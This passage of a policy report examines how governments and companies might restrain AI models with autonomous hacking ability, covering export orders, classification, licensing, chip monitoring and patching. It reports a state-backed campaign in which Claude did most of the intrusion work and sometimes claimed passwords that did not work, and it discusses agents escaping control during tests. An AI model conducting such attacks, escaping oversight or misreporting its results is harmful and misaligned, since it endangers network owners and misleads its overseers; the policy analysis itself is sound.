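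Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company had trained a new safeguard against the reported technique, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. A binding order had thus led to mostly voluntary promises, which Anthropic made knowing that the government could switch its models off again.

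### When does using a model count as an export?

The order relied partly on the "deemed export" rule, which had worried security researchers in 2015. The rule treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign colleague inside the United States as an export to that colleague's home country. It applies to colleagues on temporary work visas but not to permanent residents.

The rule applies only to a "release" of technology, and Anthropic probably did not release any to its users. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user gets answers to questions but never sees the model's weights, design or source code. The Commerce Department wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote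 access, which would have been unnecessary if the controls already covered it.

The department would most likely reply by pointing to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese laboratories do this. Enough answers may transfer some of what the weights contain. But existing rules exempt the machine-readable form of a program from deemed-export controls, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct some of the source code from it. It's hard to see why distillation should count as a release when the possibility of reconstructing source code doesn't.

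Rozenshtein also considers the argument that some individual answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed to build attack software. This argument has more legal support, but it would justify blocking only those answers. A ban on all foreign use makes sense only if the safeguards cannot reliably block those answers, which the two sides disputed. The letter also cited a provision about military intelligence users in particular countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter barred citizens of every foreign country.

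The US government had abandoned a clearer rule the year before. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but exempted open-weight models. It also capped exports of AI chips to many countries. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

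The 2025 rule would have controlled the model file, so a customer in London could still have used Fable 5. The June order was much broader in that respect. But the rule applied the same published threshold to every developer, so they could plan for it, whereas the government sent the order to one company in a private letter, three days after a launch. Anthropic said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law.

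### What a state could classify

Classification would go further than export control by also denying access to most of a country's own citizens. Under President Obama's 2009 executive order on classification, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. A model that a company builds with its own money doesn't qualify. Congress passed a law that makes nuclear weapon designs classified from the moment they are created, but it has passed no equivalent law for hacking. To classify a commercial model, the government would need either such a law or the developer's cooperation.

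Weights would be the simplest thing to protect because they sit on a limited number of machines and customers can use the model without seeing them. But Rozenshtein warns that even an export control on weights could shut out the foreign researchers a company needs to fix a model's faults, and a clearance requirement would exclude still more people. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that the AI critic Gary Marcus predicted the June order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers to go home.

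Those researchers would take their knowledge of training methods with them. A state could classify the written instructions for building a model, such as how its developers chose the data and designed the practice tasks, but it can't make an engineer forget which ideas failed. Zippe took his knowledge of the gas centrifuge out of the Soviet Union in much the same way. AI engineers also change employers far more often than nuclear weapons designers do, and many methods for training models to hack also work for other programming tasks.

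Test results are already partly secret, because the executive order of 2 June directs the National Security Agency to judge models with classified tests. Secrecy makes sense because a developer that knew the exact tasks could train its model to pass or fail them, and a detailed report might show attackers which techniques work. But it also makes results hard for developers to challenge, because they can't examine them.

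Agencies also classify the zero-days they keep for their own use, but that secrecy lasts only until someone else finds the flaw.

### What a state could not easily hide

The existence of the capability is already public. Anthropic and OpenAI announced it when they launched their models, AISI has published results from its cyber ranges, and Hugging Face learned about it from an intrusion into its systems. A government could ask developers to keep quiet about new advances, but a company that wants customers and investors has good reason to advertise them. Victims may also recognise an AI-run attack from its speed.

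Officials can't take back published research either. The basic methods for training language models, and many of those for turning them into agents, have been in print for years. American officials faced the same problem with centrifuges in 1960 and settled for classifying only new work. The same approach could apply to new AI research, but many AI researchers work outside the United States, and scientists in one country may publish what another country classifies.

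Foreign models limit classification the most. American classification orders don't bind Z.ai or DeepSeek, whose open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones at hacking by about four to seven months on most measures. Classifying a model's weights would prevent rivals from copying it directly and might also stop them from distilling its answers into their own models. Unless that slowed them a great deal, the secret would lose most of its value within a year. The principle of the hydrogen bomb stayed out of print for 28 years, but only because the other countries that worked it out also kept it secret.

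Classifying a model would also take it away from most defenders. Unlike a bomb design, a model such as Mythos Preview benefits a hospital when a browser maker uses it to find and fix hundreds of flaws. Officials could clear selected companies, roughly as they did on 26 June when they let about 100 organisations have Mythos 5 back. This would closely resemble Anthropic's own restricted access, except that the government would choose the customers.

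### Restricting the training data

A government could also act before a model exists, by limiting the data developers can train it on. In 2026, a group of researchers proposed this for biology in a five-tier scheme called Biosecurity Data Levels, a name that echoes the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. Most biological data would stay open to everyone, and controls would grow stricter for data more likely to help an AI model design or improve a dangerous virus.

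Restricting biological data is attractive because useful data are often scarce. To learn how mutations change a virus, someone has to make the variants and measure them, which takes a laboratory, staff and money. A model trained without those measurements may be poor at predicting them, and people who download it can't restore the missing knowledge just by prompting it. Restricting data is therefore one of the few safeguards that might still work after a model's weights are released. But a determined group could still obtain the data and train the model further, and honest vaccine researchers would face more paperwork.

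This approach works much less well for hacking. A model learns to find flaws from ordinary source code, published fixes and public descriptions of past flaws, all of which programmers need. Removing these from the training data would make the model worse at writing software. Developers also train models by letting them practise in simulated networks, where their own attempts produce new data. Governments and security companies could withhold private collections of exploits and records of real operations, but they mostly do so already.

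### What free-speech law leaves open

The US Constitution might forbid the government to stop a developer from publishing its model weights, but no court is known to have settled the question. Export rules exempt software that has been widely published, and Congress has barred the president from using emergency sanctions powers to block "informational materials". Both exemptions stem from the constitutional protection of free access to information, according to Harvard Law Review. The same article argues that Anthropic could plausibly have claimed the export exemption for Fable 5, although the company had never published the weights.

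The encryption cases of the 1990s are only a limited precedent for protecting model weights as speech. Judge Patel protected Daniel Bernstein's source code partly because programmers read it and use it to express ideas to one another. Nobody can read billions of numerical weights in that way. A lawyer for an open-weight developer might answer that researchers study weights and publish what they learn, so a ban on sharing the weights would also suppress that research.

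A model's answers look more like speech, because people read them. On 23 June a company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court, arguing, among other things, that Fable's output was informational material. The government lifted the controls a week later, which removed the most pressing reason for a judge to decide. In May 2025, at an early stage of an unrelated case, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that a chatbot's output was speech.

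The government's power to impose secrecy is clearest over people who work for it. Employees and contractors sign secrecy agreements when they receive clearances, and courts enforce these agreements. A company that accepted classified work on hacking models would therefore give up much of the freedom that an independent laboratory might claim. The hydrogen bomb case of 1979 left open whether officials could silence an outsider who had worked out a dangerous secret independently.

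### Governments as customers

A state that tells companies to hold back a hacking model may still want one for itself. The White House's cyber strategy of March 2026 favours wider use of AI agents to defend networks and disrupt adversaries. A separate memorandum that year covered the possible role of private firms in cyber operations. Involving more firms would give more people access to the government's tools and knowledge of its targets, which they might leak or misuse, and the NSA could not keep EternalBlue secret even within a single agency.

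The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic concerned limits on military uses of AI in general. The Defense Department wanted its AI suppliers to accept contracts allowing "any lawful purpose". Anthropic sought exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and refused the terms. According to Kahn, President Trump ordered all federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using the company's models. By early March the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which also barred defence contractors from using its models in government work. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

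The dispute shows how the government treated a supplier that tried to restrain it. It doesn't show that the Pentagon had asked Anthropic for help with cyberattacks, because hacking was not one of the two exceptions at issue. Officials punished Anthropic in February for limiting what they could do with its models, and again in June for limiting other users too little. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, presented the June order as proof that he had been right to throw the company out. Some critics saw a vendetta, but officials might reply that both actions were meant to give American forces full use of the technology and deny it to foreign rivals. Nuclear secrecy had the same aim and did not restrain the American arsenal.

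The clearest public case of a state's hackers using AI agents is a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that its Claude model had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign, such as whether to move from exploring a network to exploiting it. Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work.

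This account comes from Anthropic, whose model the hackers used, and Chinese officials routinely deny such accusations. Anthropic also left out most of the technical traces that would let other investigators check its attribution. The episode is still good evidence of demand, because someone went to considerable trouble to disguise the operation as security testing. It also suggests that a government refused service by an American company might lie to get access, as these hackers did. By late 2026, they could instead have run an open-weight model on their own machines.

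### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led a first round of AI talks in September 2026, alongside trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". Days later, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a standing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match closely except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence" wherever the Chinese wrote "AI".

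By mid-November the channel still appeared to be a plan. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Bessent's aims for the next talks included setting it up, sharing good practice in testing advanced models and keeping human judgement in control. The two sides scheduled another round for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China–US AI dialogue gets under way") in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

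Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). None of the written statements after the meeting included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how it would work or who would check compliance, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that they still have to decide which operations count as major.

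Even a well-drafted version might barely restrict AI-run hacking. Governments usually treat breaking into a foreign network to steal information as spying, not as a military operation. The campaign of November 2025 would arguably have met the standard anyway, since people approved its main steps. Requiring a human to approve each intrusion would restrict much more, but a foreign government couldn't tell whether anyone had considered the decision or just clicked a button.

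The incident channel could do more good, at least with accidents. If an American company's AI agents escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's network, an early call might keep Beijing from mistaking the break-in for an attack. The call would be harder to make if the agents belonged to an intelligence agency, because it would reveal a secret operation. Soviet and American leaders set up their hotline in 1963 while both kept building weapons, and the new channel likewise doesn't require either side to stop.

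Both governments still want to stay ahead in AI. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips in data centres abroad. Bessent called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

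### Secrecy and outside checks

Officials who classify a hacking capability also hide how they use it. Outsiders learned what the Pentagon wanted from its AI suppliers largely because Anthropic refused and said so in public. If its models had been classified, its managers could have gone to prison for describing the dispute in any detail. Just Security makes a related complaint about the June order, that private directives keep the industry and the public from knowing what threat the government is addressing. If an agency's agents broke into the wrong network, secrecy could protect the people responsible as well as the methods.

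There is also a strong case for secrecy. A full description of how someone bypassed a model's safeguards can teach others to do the same, and publishing a list of the zero-days an agency holds would let every target patch them. Foreign intelligence services read public reports as closely as journalists do, so an agency that published its rules for choosing targets might show a rival which systems it considered off limits, and the rival could hide in those systems.

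Separating two kinds of information eases much of this conflict. Attackers gain from exploits, bypass methods and detailed test results, at least until someone fixes the underlying problem. They gain very little from knowing which law an order relies on, what standard a model has to meet or who can hear an appeal. The Commerce Department kept both kinds from the public in June. Anthropic outlined the disputed technique on the day of the order and gave a fuller account on 30 June, after training a safeguard against it, much as researchers withhold the details of a software flaw until a fix is ready.

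Information about the government's own operations is harder to divide in this way. Even a yearly count of AI-run intrusions could show a rival how active an agency was, and it would not show whether any of them had been reckless. Congress's intelligence committees can examine such operations in secret, which protects the methods. But their members depend on agencies to tell them what happened, and they can't easily warn the public if they object. The zero-day board has the same weakness, but the public at least knows that it exists and how it is supposed to decide. No comparable public procedure is known for deciding when an American agency may let an AI agent attack a foreign network.

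## What could make restraint on autonomous cyber capabilities last longer?

Companies would probably withhold hacking models for longer if the law required their competitors to do the same, and they wouldn't need to withhold them for as long if defenders fixed their systems faster. Six proposals could help with one or the other, though none would do much about a capable model that people have already downloaded.

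### Turning pledges into law

If only one company holds back a model, it may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. A law could prevent this by applying the same rule to every competitor. Licensing would be the strictest option, requiring a developer to get a regulator's permission to release, or even train, a model above some level of hacking ability. Liability would leave the decision to the company but make it pay for any harm the model caused. Mandatory incident reports would show regulators, insurers and victims what had gone wrong.

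Penalties make cheating less attractive. In the two-laboratory example, a laboratory gained 2 a year by cheating. If its rival took two years to find out, it would keep its word only if it valued next year's payoff at least 0.71 times as much as this year's. That threshold would fall to 0.58 if the laboratory expected penalties to take away 1 for each year of cheating. If it expected them to take away 2, it would gain nothing by cheating.

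Fines therefore have to be large. New York's maximum fine for a repeat violation is $3 million, only 3 per cent of the value of the free use of Mythos Preview that Anthropic promised its partners. Another advantage of a law over a joint pledge is that companies obeying the same statute avoid the kind of competition lawsuit that followed Amodei's essay, because they haven't made an agreement with one another.

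The evidence for legal enforcement is indirect. Nuclear operators, which faced inspections and a regulator, improved more convincingly than chemical companies that assessed themselves.

Some liability exists already. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a law firm's advisory, warns companies that existing laws may apply when they deploy or oversee AI agents that exceed their limits. Such liability fits cases where a company's own agent breaks into someone's network. Suing a developer whose model a criminal misused would be harder, because the victim might never learn which model the criminal used. Prosecutors would also struggle to prove intent if an agent chose the target itself.

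National laws can't reach every competitor, though. An American licensing requirement would not stop Z.ai from publishing weights in China, so American companies could still lose customers to an unlicensed rival. Licensing could also protect the largest developers from competition by smaller ones that can't afford compliance staff. Incident reporting largely avoids both problems because it doesn't delay products, but for the same reason it restrains companies least.

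### An early warning system

In 2024 a group of researchers proposed a system for reporting dangerous AI capabilities, after interviewing 66 experts. They adapted it from the way researchers report software flaws:

1. A finder, such as the developer or an outside tester, discovers that a model can do something dangerous.
2. The finder tells the developer and a coordinator, preferably a government office.
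3. The coordinator judges how serious the report is and passes it to the agency responsible for that kind of danger.
4. The agency checks the finding and works with the developer and the people who run the threatened systems, before the capability becomes public.

In the researchers' example, a developer learns partway through training that a model has become much better at attacking critical infrastructure. The coordinator alerts CISA, the US agency that helps protect it. The developer tightens its security, and federal agencies use the model to find flaws so they can be repaired. A year later a hostile country builds a similar model, but its attacks achieve little.

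A year is optimistic, since open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months. But a report during training would let repairs start earlier than an announcement at launch would. Such a report would also be more reliable than a forecast such as AISI's, which was wrong about the institute's hardest cyber range.

The executive order of June 2026 and the Gold Eagle clearinghouse already provide parts of this system. But the June order is voluntary. The 2024 proposal relied on an earlier order that required developers to report some test results, and President Trump revoked that order.

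Companies have good reasons not to report dangers, since they fear that officials will leak trade secrets or respond with new restrictions. Testers may also break the law by checking for a danger, for instance if they get a model to reveal classified nuclear information. Penalties for not reporting could lead cautious companies to report so much that the coordinator misses the important reports. Legal protection and a clear definition of what to report would help with both under-reporting and over-reporting, but many of the experts interviewed in 2024 thought the existing definitions were too vague.

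### Access for defenders first

Anthropic and OpenAI already give selected defenders their strongest hacking models. They could also publish in advance the date or condition on which access will widen. Defenders would then know how long they had to prepare, and a company under commercial pressure would find it harder to reinterpret its promise.

Software security offers a precedent. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Makers know the deadline from the start, so they can't postpone the repair indefinitely by asking for more time.

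A fixed end date for restricted access is easy for outsiders to check, but it may arrive before maintainers have finished fixing the flaws reported to them. Ending the restriction once they have fixed, say, 90 per cent of the serious ones would follow the danger more closely. But open-source repairs are so far behind that this condition might not be met for years, and the company would probably do the counting. A company could combine a condition with a final date. It could also promise to give more defenders access as soon as independent testers found an open-weight model of similar ability, because attackers would have that model too.

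Mosk's study supports giving defenders early access, since firms with that access disclosed many more flaws. It doesn't test whether a published end date helps. OpenAI has promised wider access to GPT-6 Cyber over time, which gives excluded defenders little basis for planning.

The comparison with Project Zero also has a serious weakness, because its deadline makes public a single flaw that the maker has usually fixed, whereas releasing a hacking model lets attackers search for undiscovered flaws. A fixed date could therefore commit a company to a release that its own tests show to be dangerous. But if the company keeps the right to postpone, outsiders can't rely on the date.

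### Verified international limits

An agreement between governments could reach developers that one country's law can't. After studying five security arrangements, Wasil and colleagues conclude that an AI agreement would need strong verification. Under START I, a treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, each side stationed inspectors around the clock at some of the other's facilities. The inspectors could check every vehicle large enough to hold a weapon limited by the treaty.

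Even good verification depends on countries' continuing consent. Russia halted inspections under the New START treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, though both it and the United States said they would keep to the limits on weapons. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no replacement (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026, *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*). The body that enforces the chemical weapons treaty can send inspectors to any member country. Syria used chemical weapons anyway, and the other members suspended some of its rights.

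Wasil and colleagues also find that agreements attract members by offering them benefits. The nuclear and chemical agencies, for example, help countries with peaceful uses of the technology. An AI agreement might similarly help countries find and fix software flaws if they accept inspections.

Inspectors would still need something to inspect, and a file of model weights fits on a disk that someone could carry past any checkpoint. Many proposals therefore focus on the chips that train the models. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, combine several of these into what they call a "Compute Pause Button". One of the authors works for PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. The scheme has three parts:

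- a registry tracks advanced chips from the factory to their owners, and sellers check who their customers are;
- governments limit how many calculations a developer may use to train one model, and control the production and export of chips;
- the chips themselves enforce the limits, for example by refusing to work without a licence.

Large training runs are easy to notice. Regulatory proposals often include thresholds of 10²⁵ calculations for one training run and 10²⁰ calculations a second for a group of connected chips. A group that fast could finish such a run in 10⁵ seconds, or about 28 hours, at full speed. It would need roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the standard choice for this work in 2023, and enough electricity for a small city, so it would be hard to hide from a registry or a satellite.

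But a patient cheat could use a hundredth as many chips and finish in about 116 days. Inspectors would then have to track groups of about 1,000 chips, which are far more common. Better training methods also reduce the number of calculations needed. If that number halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁵ calculations today would need an eighth as many three years from now. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest having experts regularly lower the threshold. They acknowledge that some of the mechanisms, especially changes to the chips, aren't ready to use.

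Chip monitoring does little about small models. A developer can train one on a larger model's answers, or specialise it in hacking, without approaching the threshold. Monitoring does even less about models whose weights are already public, because altering or running a published model takes far less computing power than training it did. Limits on training could delay the next generation of models, but they wouldn't remove the current one. A registry might show who owned the chip that ran a model, but not whether the owner was testing a bank's defences or stealing from it.

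The scheme would make cheating by large developers quicker to discover, and counting chips reveals fewer secrets than searching an intelligence agency for exploits. But the politics are discouraging. Shaw and colleagues report that negotiators at the 2026 review of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty removed every mention of AI from their draft and still couldn't agree on a final document.

### Rules for governments' own agents

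Most of these proposals restrain companies, but governments also want hacking agents. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (Ee, Rosen and colleagues, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, March 2026) considers agents that could run whole hacking campaigns as capably as top criminal or state-backed hackers. Their shorter account in Just Security, *When AI Runs the Operations*, sets the minimum capability for such an agent as doing work that now takes tens of experienced hackers several months and at least a million dollars.

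The authors don't propose a ban, because they think governments have too much to gain from such agents to accept one. Their main policy measures are narrower:

- Intelligence agencies would track who was acquiring the agents, and companies would report serious incidents in a standard form.
- Cloud providers, banks and AI companies would check who was behind an agent that rented computers, moved money or used a model.
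- Governments would help poorly funded utilities and hospitals to defend themselves.
- States would promise not to use the agents against nuclear command systems, and would confirm that the existing norms on critical infrastructure apply to them.
- Senior officials would approve each high-risk operation after a written risk assessment, and legislators would oversee the programme.

The promise about nuclear command systems has the best chance of lasting, because a country that broke it might be mistaken for one preparing a nuclear attack. A later article in Just Security adds that an agent ordered to attack real targets could, if it escaped control, do far more damage than the agents that broke into Hugging Face did, and could even provoke a military confrontation. A government therefore has selfish reasons to require careful approval, and the United States already requires something similar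 for covert action.

Other countries couldn't verify that a government was following the approval rules. An AI agent spying inside a military network may look just like one waiting to disable it, and each government would decide for itself which operations counted as high-risk. Russia accepted the norm against attacking power supplies five months before the 2015 blackout in Ukraine. The rules are therefore more likely to prevent accidents than deliberate attacks.

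### A standing forum

On 8 and 9 April 2026, just after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, more than 100 people from AI companies, governments and research institutes met at Asilomar to discuss nuclear and biological risks. Herzog, Berke and colleagues helped to run the meeting. Their paper, *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (2026), calls for a standing forum in which developers and outside security experts would decide together which new capabilities need closer scrutiny or limits. Developers usually see a capability first, but weapons experts are better at judging when it becomes dangerous.

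Actors could prevent well-meant mistakes by pooling their judgement. In the earlier example of a harmful action, four actors deciding alone had about a 50 per cent chance that at least one would wrongly go ahead. If they averaged their estimates, the standard deviation of the error would fall from 1 to 0.5, and the chance that the group would wrongly go ahead would fall to about 2 per cent. The benefit would be smaller if they all relied on the same misleading test, because their errors would no longer be independent.

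The forum would need a wider remit to help with hacking. In *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) ask developers to assess new capabilities before release, but the principles cover hacking only where it threatens nuclear or biological facilities. The forum would also need permanent staff who could consult members within days, because its second meeting is planned for April 2027, a year after the first, whereas OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra in about 11 weeks.

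It would also have no power over a company that ignored it. Shaw and colleagues say that several leading AI companies and some governments support continuing the process, but that many firms and investors don't yet see nuclear and biological restraint as their responsibility. The biologists of 1975 had an easier task, since many of those at Asilomar did the experiments themselves and the NIH soon made their advice a condition of its grants. Rival AI companies that met to decide what to hold back might also face another competition lawsuit unless the government gave them permission.

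### The case for defence instead

Some critics think this effort would be better spent on patching, safer software and defensive tools that anyone can use. A repaired flaw stays repaired whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign government or an escaped AI agent, and whatever model is used. This work also doesn't require trusting a rival's promise or negotiating an inspection.

Safer programming can also remove whole classes of flaws. Many serious flaws occur because a program reads or writes the wrong part of a computer's memory, and some newer languages largely prevent this. Google reported in 2024 that such errors had fallen from 76 to 24 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities over about five years, as its programmers wrote more new code in those languages.

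The earlier formula for unpatched systems gives this view some support. Its result depends only on the ratio of the lead to the time it takes to halve the number of unpatched systems, so patching twice as fast helps as much as doubling the lead. If the lead is six months and halving takes 12, 71 per cent of systems are still exposed when the lead ends. Doubling the lead or cutting the halving time to six months would each reduce that to 50 per cent. But closed-model developers can't double the lead on their own, because it also depends on when others publish weights. Faster patching, once achieved, also helps with every later model.

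The same formula shows why defenders still need some restraint. With no lead, every system is exposed on the first day, however fast its owner patches it. Rewriting old software also takes years.

Better tools can even slow repairs. The maintainers of curl stopped paying for reports of flaws after low-quality AI-written reports swamped them, according to an article in Just Security. The article recommends tools that help overstretched organisations list the software they run and decide which fixes to install first. It expects companies to neglect such products because the customers have little money, so it calls for governments and charities to fund them.

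Defence and restraint compete for officials' attention but less for money, because a developer bears most of the cost of delaying its own model, while a hospital or a taxpayer pays for the hospital's new software. The argument for prioritising defence over restraint is strongest when restraint means treaties or redesigned chips, which could take years to arrive. It is weaker when restraint means giving defenders a head start, because that gives them time to do the patching that critics of restraint want.

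### What each measure would change, and how soon

The times in the table are rough estimates based on how long comparable measures took. Anthropic expanded Glasswing from about 50 to about 200 organisations in eight weeks. New York's law takes effect more than a year after the legislature first passed it. The test-ban talks took almost five years to produce a treaty, and the United States took eight years to issue its rule on intrusion software.

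| Proposal | Condition it would change | Time it would probably need |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing, liability and incident reports | Reduces the gain from a breach and adds outside enforcement | One to three years, with incident reports first |
| Early warning | Shortens the delay before others respond | Months if voluntary, a year or more if compulsory |
| Priority access with a published end | Makes a promise harder to reinterpret and gives defenders time | Weeks |
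| International limits with chip monitoring | Makes large breaches easier to detect and limits the number of capable developers | Five years or more, though a chip registry could come sooner |
| Rules for governments' own agents | Puts senior officials in charge of the riskiest decisions | Months for national rules, years for an international promise |
| Standing forum | Lets a group judge the danger together | About a year to set up, longer to gain influence |
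| Patching and safer software | Shortens the time that restraint has to last | Months to support maintainers, many years to replace old code |
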